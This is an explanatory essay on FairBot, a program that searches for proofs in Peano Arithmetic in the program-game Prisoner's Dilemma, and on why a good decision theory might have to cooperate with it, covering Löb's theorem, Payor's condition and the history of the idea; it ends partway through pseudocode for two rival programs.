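# Must a good decision theory cooperate with FairBot?

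## What is FairBot, and why do two FairBots cooperate?

FairBot is a computer program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in game theory, against another program whose source code it can read. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev published a close relative of the program in 2010, and six authors gave it its present form in 2013. Since then it has been a test case in a dispute about what it means to choose rationally.

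A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's options, beliefs and preferences and picks out the rational option. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, holding fixed whatever they cannot influence. Logical decision theories, such as functional and updateless decision theory, tell an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure wherever that output is computed or predicted. Many decision theorists hold that any adequate theory must reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. Others hold that defecting against it can be rational, or that nothing makes FairBot special among the many programs one could write. Judging between these views takes some understanding of how FairBot works, and in particular of why two FairBots cooperate, which is less obvious than it looks.

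### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs are as follows.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 each | 0 for the first, 3 for the second |
| First player defects | 3 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

The first player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the second player does. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the second player, so if both reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. The numbers represent everything the players care about, including kindness. A player who would rather both get 2 than take 3 and leave the other with 0 has different payoffs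 and is playing a different game.

In the program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players collect the payoffs. There is still only one round, so nobody can punish a defection afterwards. The only new element is that each program can work out something about its opponent before it picks a move.

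Some programs ignore what they read. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. DefectBot never scores 0, but two DefectBots get only 1 each, and their programmers might reasonably hope for more.

CliqueBot is the oldest improvement. It compares the opponent's source code with its own and cooperates only if they match character for character. It can do this because a program can contain a usable copy of its own text, a technique called quining, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that this is always possible. Two identical CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. CliqueBot defects against every other program, so it never cooperates with a defector.

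CliqueBot's weakness is that it looks only at its opponent's text. Suppose two people each write a CliqueBot, but one names a variable differently. The two programs do exactly the same job, yet both defect because their texts differ. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An author can add a list of other acceptable programs, but must then decide in advance which programs to include, and CliqueBot still can't evaluate an opponent that its author failed to foresee.

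A better approach is to look at what the opponent does. The direct way is to run the opponent's program, with one's own code as its input, and copy the result. But if the opponent works in the same way, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever returns a move. A proof can avoid this regress, because one can often prove what a program will do without running it.

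### Proof, provability and consistency

FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. The axioms of PA cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A machine can therefore check any proposed proof and go through all possible proofs one after another.

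We can code programs, and the steps they run through, as numbers, so "program X returns C when given program Y" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not be able to prove. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can code them as numbers too, and "there is a proof of φ in PA" is also a statement of arithmetic. It is usually written □φ and read "φ is provable in PA". The box comes from modal logic, where it often stands for necessity or knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity and knowledge.

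The argument about FairBot uses three facts about the box.

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, since checking a given proof is a finite calculation.
- PA proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them into a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

A fourth property, that PA proves □φ → φ for every φ (whatever is provable is true), does not hold. When φ is ⊥, a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1, the formula is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove this statement unless PA is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything.

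Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, and most believe the stronger claim that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. They can add the axiom that PA is consistent to PA itself, which gives a theory called PA+1. Adding the axiom that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and n such steps give PA+n. Each theory proves things that the previous one cannot.

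DefectBot gives a small example of the difference. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove "there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so to prove that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom and proves the statement in one line. This distinction explains why two FairBots cooperate instead of defecting.

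### What FairBot does

In pseudocode FairBot is very short:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

X is the opponent's source code, and X(FairBot) is the move the opponent makes on reading FairBot's. FairBot mentions itself in its own definition, which the quining trick allows. Write FB(X) for the statement "FairBot cooperates with X" and X(FB) for "X cooperates with FairBot", and the whole program comes down to one formula:

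FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

Without a limit, FairBot's search for a proof would run forever whenever no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the players as formulas of arithmetic, so a player cooperates if the corresponding statement is true, whether or not a machine could ever finish computing it. A version of FairBot that can run on a real computer has to stop searching at some maximum proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduces a version of Löb's theorem, the result behind FairBot's cooperation, for reasoners with limited resources like this one.

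If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, X then does cooperate, so FairBot never ends up with 0.

FairBot's moves against the simple programs follow directly from its definition. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it. PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, and FairBot therefore defects too. In all three cases, we can work out the opponent's move without first knowing FairBot's. When two FairBots play each other, each one's move depends on what PA can prove about the other's.

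### Two FairBots: why it looks as if it could go either way

Two people could each write a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. The first, FairBot₁, cooperates if there is a proof that the second, FairBot₂, cooperates, and FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ does.

Mutual cooperation would fit these rules, though circularly, since each FairBot cooperates because the other provably does. Mutual defection seems to fit them just as well, since each finds no proof of cooperation and defects because the other has done the same. LaVictoire acknowledges in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the June 2013 forum post announcing the paper, that both outcomes intuitively look stable. One might even expect the two programs to defect, on the ground that one of them has to go first and neither can.

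If the programs responded directly to each other's moves, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would really be tied. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The rules would then be A ↔ B and B ↔ A, which are satisfied whether A and B are both true or both false, so they wouldn't determine the outcome. Earlier attempts to define strategies by such mutual conditions had this problem. Barasz and colleagues report that many interesting cases have several solutions or none.

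FairBot's rules, however, are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Each program cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the other cooperates. When every statement on the right-hand side is inside a box, provability logic guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Either mutual cooperation or mutual defection must therefore be impossible.

### Löb's theorem and the proof of cooperation

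The tool that finds the solution is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

In words, if PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some particular φ, then it can prove φ itself. This seems strange at first, because the conditional seems to express only confidence in PA's proofs, and one would expect PA to prove it for every φ, even those it cannot prove.

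Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which says that PA does not prove φ. But PA fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

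Logicians mostly read Löb's theorem as a limit on what a theory can establish about its own reliability. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a forum post of November 2025, describes a more constructive use. If we can make □φ → φ provable for some outcome φ that we want, then φ follows from the theorem. A FairBot's programmer does this by writing "if there is a proof that you cooperate, I cooperate" into the code, which makes a link from provability to fact true by construction.

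For a FairBot facing an exact copy of itself the proof takes one step. There is then a single statement, FB(FB), and the definition gives □FB(FB) → FB(FB), to which Löb's theorem applies at once. But the identity of the two programs is an accident, and a suspicious reader could think that it does the work, as it does for CliqueBot. So Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Slepnev, also prove it for two separately written FairBots. With A and B as before:

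1. PA proves □B → A, and PA proves □A → B. Each is one half of a FairBot's definition, and PA can establish it by inspecting the source code.
2. PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two statements of line 1.
3. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" contains all that is needed for a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), by lines 3 and 2.
5. PA proves A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4, with "A and B" in the place of φ.

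By line 5, PA proves that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. FairBot₁ searches for such a proof, so it finds one and cooperates. FairBot₂ likewise finds a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, so it cooperates too, and each scores 2. Neither program has to act first, because each searches a fixed set of proofs instead of waiting for the other to act.

The five lines don't depend on how the programs are written, as long as PA can verify the two conditionals in line 1. FairBot therefore improves on CliqueBot, because two FairBots cooperate even if they were written in different languages by programmers who have never met.

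The payoffs to the program named at the left of each row are then as follows.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot | against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 if the texts match, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and they designed a successor, PrudentBot, to fix it.

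### Why the same argument does not prove defection

If Löb's theorem can turn a circle of cooperation into a proof, it seems that it should be able to do the same for a circle of defection. To apply it one would need PA to prove

□(¬A ∧ ¬B) → (¬A ∧ ¬B),

that is, "if both programs provably defect, then both defect".

Suppose, then, that PA proves ¬B, that is, that FairBot₂ defects. FairBot₁ defects only if there is no proof of B. A proof of B as well as ¬B would make PA inconsistent, so FairBot₁ defects if PA is consistent. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out the case where it is inconsistent and proves every statement, including B, which would make FairBot₁ cooperate. Line 1 of the proof therefore has no counterpart for defection, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied to prove mutual defection.

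Moving up the tower does not help, because the same gap appears at every level. PA+1 has the missing axiom and proves "if PA proves ¬B, then FairBot₁ defects". But using Löb's theorem within PA+1 requires the premise for provability in PA+1, "if PA+1 proves ¬B, then FairBot₁ defects". Proving this premise requires the consistency of PA+1, which only PA+2 supplies.

The tie is broken because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it fails to find one. A theory can confirm that a proof exists by exhibiting it. Confirming that no proof exists is much harder, and in these cases PA cannot do it. Now consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. For two of these programs, let A and B stand for "the first defects" and "the second defects". The five lines above then apply word for word and show that both defect. Löb's theorem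 therefore leads to whichever move the programs make on finding a proof, which for FairBot is cooperation.

### Payor's condition

Many people who can follow each step of the proof still find it unsatisfying, because it shows that FairBots cooperate but gives little idea of how a player in that position could reason its way to cooperating. An equivalent definition by James Payor makes that reasoning clearer.

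Let A now mean "the program cooperates" and B "its opponent cooperates", where the opponent can be anything. FairBot's rule is A ↔ □B. Payor's is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

Payorian FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that if there is a proof that Payorian FairBot cooperates, then the opponent cooperates. This condition looks easier to satisfy than FairBot's, which requires a proof that the opponent cooperates without that assumption. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post of March 2026, treated the two as different programs. A July follow-up, "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", retracted that claim.

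To see that they are the same, follow the method in *Is there only one FairBot* and put □B in the place of A in Payor's condition. The result is

□B ↔ □(□□B → B),

and PA proves it in both directions.

- From left to right: B implies "if □□B then B" by ordinary logic, so from a proof of B one gets a proof of □□B → B.
- From right to left: suppose PA proves □□B → B. It also proves □B → □□B, the third of the facts about the box, and therefore □B → B. By Löb's theorem it proves B. PA can carry out this reasoning about itself, so the implication is a theorem of PA.

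So □B satisfies Payor's condition. Since every A on the right-hand side of that condition is inside a box, all its solutions are provably equivalent, so any program that obeys Payor's rule obeys A ↔ □B. Conversely, a program that obeys A ↔ □B satisfies Payor's condition by substitution.

It helps to ask when a program of this kind *defects*. The key step is in a comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Andrew Critch's 2023 post on Payor's idea. By elementary logic, A is false exactly when PA cannot rule out "□A and not B", which means that the opponent defects even though there is a proof that the program cooperates. In 2026 this combination was named betrayal. Payor's rule is therefore to *defect only if the opponent might betray you*, where "might" means that PA cannot rule it out.

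With this reading the cooperation of two fair players takes a few short steps.

1. A fair player never betrays anyone. Suppose there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. Then there is a proof that the opponent does not betray the player, because betraying someone involves defecting. A fair player defects only where betrayal is possible, so this one cooperates. In symbols, □B → A.
2. The opponent is fair as well, so by the same reasoning it never betrays anyone either: □A → B.
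3. PA proves step 2, and hence proves □(□A → B). PA has ruled out betrayal.
4. By Payor's rule, the player cooperates. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the opponent cooperates.

Two FairBots avoid the circular suspicion that made mutual defection look possible. A FairBot doesn't have to start by establishing that its opponent will cooperate, only that the opponent would not defect against a player it had proved would cooperate, and the opponent's source code shows this.

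None of the four steps uses Löb's theorem. They follow the pattern of Payor's lemma: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The six-line proof in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* uses only the first two of the three facts about the box, so it holds in even the weakest of the standard modal logics. The March 2026 post also compares the proofs by drawing each as a diagram of imagined situations, each nested in the one before. The proof from Payor's rule goes two levels deep, and the proof from the original rule goes four.

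The case for FairBot's cooperation still relies on Löb's theorem. The proof of cooperation no longer uses it, but the proof that Payor's rule and FairBot's rule are equivalent does, in the step from right to left. *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the same point about the two results in general. Payor later added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), saying that his constructions might be closer to a plain use of Löb's theorem than he had first thought. Still, a proof of cooperation that doesn't use the theorem is an improvement for a reader who wants to know why a FairBot would cooperate.

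### Where FairBot came from

The idea of letting players read each other's programs is more than twenty years older than FairBot. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore proposed modelling rational players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that exchange their code numbers before they play. He did not think that this made cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rational. According to Barasz and colleagues, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, also in the 1980s, each described a program that always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Both described the program now called CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and observed that two CliqueBots form what he called a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

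The step from comparing texts to searching for proofs came in 2010, when Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, posted two puzzles on the internet forum LessWrong under the title *AI cooperation in practice*. In the first, a program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. In the second, two programs, possibly with different proof systems and length limits, each return 1 on finding a proof that both return the same value. He meant this as a formal version of a strategy of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, roughly "I cooperate if and only if I expect you to cooperate if and only if I cooperate", which people had previously known how to carry out only for identical programs. Slepnev thought that the first program would return 1 and that the two in the second puzzle would cooperate, but he called the proof tentative and said that he had been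 studying the subject for four days.

His condition was A ↔ □(A ↔ B), which means the program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the two moves match. *Is there only one FairBot* shows by the same substitution that this is also equivalent to FairBot's condition, A ↔ □B. People have now arrived at FairBot by three routes that at first looked different.

FairBot's name and standard definition became widely known through work by Barasz, Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky that began at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. LaVictoire announced the preprint that June in a post listing what one should want from a good program for this game. The list includes mutual cooperation with FairBot, which he calls the best action by common sense. The FairBot requirement extends this criterion from programs to theories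 of rational choice, so that an adequate decision theory must reach mutual cooperation with FairBot.

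## Why would a good decision theory have to cooperate with FairBot?

LaVictoire's post calls mutual cooperation with FairBot the best action by common sense, but doesn't argue for it. The most direct argument would be about payoffs.

### The payoff argument

An agent can't get the highest payoff, 3, against FairBot, because it would have to defect while FairBot cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector. The remaining payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating while FairBot defects. CooperateBot gets 2 against FairBot, so 2 is possible. A good decision theory should therefore get its followers 2, which requires mutual cooperation.

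The argument makes three assumptions:

- FairBot's proof system is sound.
- The agent's way of deciding settles what FairBot can prove.
- We should judge decision theories by what their followers get.

The assumption about soundness is the safest. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with every opponent, and DefectBot would get 3, but few people worry that it is. If FairBot runs on a real computer, against an opponent that always returns a move, the argument needs only consistency. PA can prove the result of any finished computation, so if the opponent defects, PA proves that it defects, and a consistent PA cannot also prove that it cooperates.

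The assumption that the agent settles what FairBot can prove needs more care, because FairBot cooperates only if PA can prove that the agent cooperates. Suppose a program defects if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise cooperates. If PA is consistent, this program always cooperates, but PA can't prove that it does, since PA would then be proving its own consistency. FairBot therefore defects, and the program gets 0. An agent with an excellent decision theory would also get 0 by cooperating if PA couldn't prove that its reasoning leads it to cooperate. It would do better to defect and get 1.

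The payoff argument also depends on who is choosing, and when. A programmer who knows that the opponent will be FairBot can get a payoff of 2 by submitting CooperateBot. Causal and logical decision theories agree on this, because submitting a program causes FairBot to read and respond to it. But suppose that FairBot already has the agent's source code and the agent is about to move. Nothing the agent does now can change whether PA proves that it cooperates. Causal decision theory therefore holds FairBot's move fixed and recommends defecting, which earns one more point whichever move FairBot makes. According to logical decision theories, the agent should choose as if its decision settled what PA proves, and should therefore cooperate. The FairBot requirement is about an agent in this position, so the payoff argument assumes that the agent should choose in this way, which causal decision theorists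 deny.

One might try to avoid this dispute by judging theories only by their results. Agents that provably cooperate with FairBot get 2 and agents that defect get 1, whatever they can influence at the moment of choice. In 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz identified the same intuition behind functional decision theory, that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

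The standard needs some restriction, however. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2026) gives the example of someone who works out which decision theory you follow, punches you if it is one particular theory, and gives you a million dollars if it isn't. Followers of that theory do badly, but this doesn't seem to be the theory's fault. His guest Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, replies that most people would want the outcome to depend on the agent's behavior rather than its theory, though he suspects this condition is still too weak.

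FairBot roughly meets that condition. It responds to what PA proves about its opponent's move, and the opponent can use any decision theory to choose that move. But if two programs both cooperate and PA can prove this of only one of them, FairBot can treat them differently.

### Why not cooperate with CooperateBot too?

The payoffs against the three simplest opponents suggest that the requirement to cooperate with FairBot doesn't come from a preference for niceness.

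| Opponent | Payoff for provably cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 |

CooperateBot and DefectBot make the same move whatever the agent does, so the agent gets one more point by defecting against either. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with it. The payoff argument therefore supports cooperating with FairBot and defecting against CooperateBot, because each choice earns the agent more points.

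Defecting against CooperateBot can look ungrateful, so one might object that FairBot's cooperation with it is a strength rather than a flaw. Barasz and colleagues reply that it is too tempting to think of these programs as people, and they offer a deliberately silly example to counter this. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect your friends. But the virus also has a "choice" of whether to mutate and make you so ill that you have to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this.

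With the payoffs used here, you would get 3 for staying at home with a mild cold and 2 for going out with one. If the virus mutated, you would get 1 for having tried to stay at home and 0 for having gone out. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus as CooperateBot. Nobody thinks you should go out and infect your friends in return for the virus not mutating.

LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks in the post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues. The world isn't divided into agents and non-agents, and we can describe any natural process that doesn't predict our actions as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. An agent that cooperates with every CooperateBot would therefore make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

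The paper adds two qualifications in a footnote. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and based its mutations on the prediction, you might well negotiate with it. And if you cared about viruses as much as about your friends, the payoffs would change and the situation would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second qualification also applies to anyone who thinks that repaying unconditional cooperation is a virtue. They may be right, but then they value the other player's payoff, and the numbers in the table should already reflect that.

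The cold virus example is a good argument against cooperating with CooperateBot, but it doesn't show that you should cooperate with FairBot, because staying at home is also the right choice under causal decision theory. To extend the argument to FairBot, you have to assume that an opponent's dependence on a prediction of your move matters in the same way as ordinary causal influence, which is again the assumption that the agent determines what FairBot can prove.

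There is a better defence of cooperating with CooperateBot than kindness. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld points out that tit-for-tat also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Most people think tit-for-tat is a reasonable strategy for repeated games; it starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld also says that if you face a CooperateBot in a program game, something odd is probably going on. Another program may be simulating you to find out how you treat it.

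A commenter on the 2013 post described a family of programs that cooperate with FairBot. The program at level 0 is CooperateBot. At each higher level, the program works out what its opponent would do against the program one level down, and makes that move itself. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the level-1 program cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this, so FairBot cooperates in return and gets 2. The same happens at every level.

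PrudentBot, FairBot's successor, does worse than FairBot against most of the family. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. The level-1 program copies this defection, and both it and PrudentBot get 1. The same happens at every higher level.

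PrudentBot therefore gains one point over FairBot against each CooperateBot and loses one against each program higher up. A commenter in the thread accepted the example but was content to defect against the whole family, arguing that CooperateBots occur naturally and the more elaborate programs don't. Filan likewise notes that people submit naive programs to real tournaments, and that one wants to exploit them.

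How an agent should treat CooperateBot thus depends on who else might respond to that treatment. If nobody will, the agent should defect. If enough other programs base their moves on how it treats CooperateBot, it should cooperate. Supporters of the requirement give the same reason for cooperating with FairBot, whose move also depends on the agent's.

### Superrationality

The idea that rational players could cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is much older than FairBot. According to Barasz and colleagues, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who each know that the other is rational should be able to cooperate. They quote a summary by J. V. Howard that uses the same payoffs of 2 and 1. In it, one player reasons that the other is very like him and in the same situation, so the other will make the same decision he does, just as two good students given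 the same sum will get the same answer. Both will then get 1 if he defects and 2 if he cooperates, so he should cooperate.

Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, called this kind of reasoning superrationality and tested it on twenty friends. Each had to choose a single move to play against all nineteen others, for real money and without consulting anyone. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter expected a majority to see that reasoning would lead them all to the same answer, and that they should therefore cooperate.

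Fourteen of them defected, and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several defectors gave the standard argument that their choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. One defector, Scott Buresh, did assume he was typical. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the group would cooperate, calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Even the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter, who thought they had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector.

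Hofstadter replied to the standard argument with an example from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but if one works out that the answer is 39, she can be sure that the other will get 39 too, provided he divides correctly. Hofstadter thought that a valid argument for cooperating would be just as compelling to every rational player. So a player who finds such an argument learns what the others will do, without causing them to do it.

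The analogy only works if there is a correct answer that everyone will find, and Hofstadter's own experiment is evidence against this. Twenty bright people faced the same problem and did not all reach the same answer. Anyone who cooperated because they were sure the others would too would have earned $15, less than they would have earned by defecting. Hofstadter could reply that his friends weren't superrational. He defines superrational players as those who take into account that they are in a group of superrational players. But then the argument only works for a player who already knows that the others are superrational, and his letter gave his friends no way to find that out.

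FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whereas Howard's player assumes that the other will do as he does. The opponent doesn't have to resemble FairBot, and usually won't. FairBot's code contains no payoffs and no reasoning about what is best. LaVictoire nevertheless saw the result as an illustration of superrationality, and was pleased that the two programs could cooperate for genuine reasons without being clones.

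Replacing similarity with proof also changes which outcomes are possible. For Howard's players, similarity rules out payoffs of both 3 and 0, so each player only has to compare 2 with 1. FairBot's search for a proof rules out 3, but an agent can still get 0 if it cooperates and PA can't prove that it does. Superrationality therefore supports the requirement only for agents whose cooperation would be provable in PA.

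It also doesn't give much independent support, even for those agents. People who accept Hofstadter's argument about the schoolchildren will accept that an agent can treat FairBot's proof as depending on its decision. But Hofstadter's friends could object, as they did to him, that what they do now won't affect whether the proof exists. Barasz and colleagues describe superrationality as controversial, and when they ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, they answer "no, not yet", citing the artificial assumption that players can exchange source code with perfect reliability and the enormous computations that might be necessary.

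### Failing an easy test

Another argument is that, among opponents that protect themselves, FairBot is about the easiest to cooperate with. If an agent can't cooperate with FairBot, it is hard to see whom it could cooperate with.

There is some mathematical support for the claim that FairBot is simple. Barasz and colleagues use the term modal agent for a program whose move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves against it and against simpler modal agents. A modal agent has rank 0 if it considers only how the opponent treats it, and never how the opponent treats third parties. In a comment on *Is there only one FairBot*, a reader who had worked on the question with an AI model reported that among rank-0 agents whose definitions don't place one box inside another, FairBot is the only one that is both unexploitable and cooperates with itself, up to equivalence. Only four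 kinds of agent in this class are unexploitable:

- DefectBot.
- The agent that cooperates if PA is inconsistent.
- The agent that cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.
- FairBot.

The agent that demands consistency is FairBot with a harmless-looking condition added. If PA is consistent, the two agents make the same moves against any opponent that treats them alike. But the added condition makes two copies of the agent defect against each other, because for one copy to cooperate, PA would have to prove that the other cooperates, and therefore that PA is consistent.

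FairBot is the simplest unexploitable program that cooperates with itself, but it isn't the only one if definitions may put one box inside another. For example, a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates also has both properties.

An agent can fail with FairBot without failing with most other programs, as Masquerade, an earlier program by LaVictoire, shows. Masquerade works out how its opponent would treat several simpler programs, such as DefectBot and a version of FairBot, and picks the one that would do best. It then checks whether the opponent would treat Masquerade the same way, and if so makes that program's move. According to LaVictoire's post announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues, Masquerade does not reach mutual cooperation with the original FairBot, but it does with some more complicated variants. To choose among the simpler programs,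 Masquerade has to establish that certain proof searches will fail, which can't be proved in PA. The original FairBot searches only in PA, so it finds no proof that Masquerade cooperates, and defects. The more complicated variants also use stronger theories, in which they can trace what Masquerade does.

The argument is more convincing as advice to programmers. Filan observes that complicated programs are harder for others to prove things about, and that in a world of programs that search for proofs, one wants to be fairly easy to prove things about. One commenter in 2013 suggested seeing PrudentBot as the work of a programmer who knows that all sorts of intelligent agents will examine the code, and who simplifies it in a way that errs on the side of cooperation. On this view, PrudentBot isn't an attempt to approximate a decision theory.

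But if this is why a program should cooperate with FairBot, it doesn't show that a decision theory must. A programmer can follow any decision theory, including causal decision theory, and conclude that a simple, cooperative program is the best one to submit. The program would cooperate with FairBot because the programmer expected such opponents, whether or not the programmer's theory would recommend cooperating at the moment of choice.

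The advice also depends on which opponents are likely. A participant in the 2013 discussion said he wouldn't enter a proof-searching program in the tournament then under way, because it would run out of time before finding the proofs it needed. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* treats cooperation between two fair players as the simplest interesting exercise with agents that search for proofs, but concedes that playing fair "isn't playing to win".

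### The requirement as a design criterion

For LaVictoire and his co-authors, cooperation with FairBot was first of all something to aim for when writing programs. His announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues says that a program that improves on FairBot should at least:

- be unexploitable;
- cooperate with itself and with FairBot;
- defect against CooperateBot and many similarly exploitable programs.

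Masquerade did almost all of this, but the fault he mentioned was that it failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff wrote software to calculate the outcome of a match between any two reasonably simple modal agents. They then found PrudentBot, which meets every condition on the list.

Citing PrudentBot as evidence that good programs cooperate with FairBot would be circular, because the group was looking for a program that did so and would have rejected PrudentBot if it hadn't. PrudentBot does show that the conditions are compatible, which was not obvious beforehand. An agent can cooperate with FairBot without becoming exploitable or giving up the extra point against CooperateBot. This removes one possible objection to the requirement, that it requires giving up too much elsewhere, but it isn't a reason to accept the requirement.

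Without the intuition that puts FairBot on the list, the other conditions would not be enough to require cooperation with it. A commenter on the announcement proposed two programs that, by the commenter's calculation, are unexploitable, cooperate with themselves and defect against CooperateBot. FairBot defects against both of them. They meet the remaining conditions as well as PrudentBot does, and they are arguably more natural, since neither has to check how its opponent would treat DefectBot.

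The commenter thought FairBot might be at fault. Another participant found this interesting but was not persuaded, and replied that "a good decision theory had better achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot". A third asked why.

The best available answer is the payoff argument, that the two programs get 1 against FairBot while PrudentBot gets 2. This argument isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on how anyone found PrudentBot. But it counts against the theories behind the two programs only if FairBot's treatment of them fairly measures how well they decide, which their author doubted.

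## Why do some carefully designed programs defect against FairBot?

In the 2013 discussion of the preprint by Barasz and colleagues, a commenter proposed two short programs, referred to here as program A and program B. X is the opponent.

```
A(X):
    if PA proves a contradiction:
        return D
    if PA proves "A(X) = X(A)":
        return C
    return D

B(X):
    if PA proves "if B(X) = C, then X(B) = C"
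       and PA does not prove "if B(X) = D, then X(B) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

Writing A(X) for "A cooperates with X", as with FairBot, the two rules are

A(X) ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □(A(X) ↔ X(A)),

B(X) ↔ □(B(X) → X(B)) ∧ ¬□(¬B(X) → X(B)).

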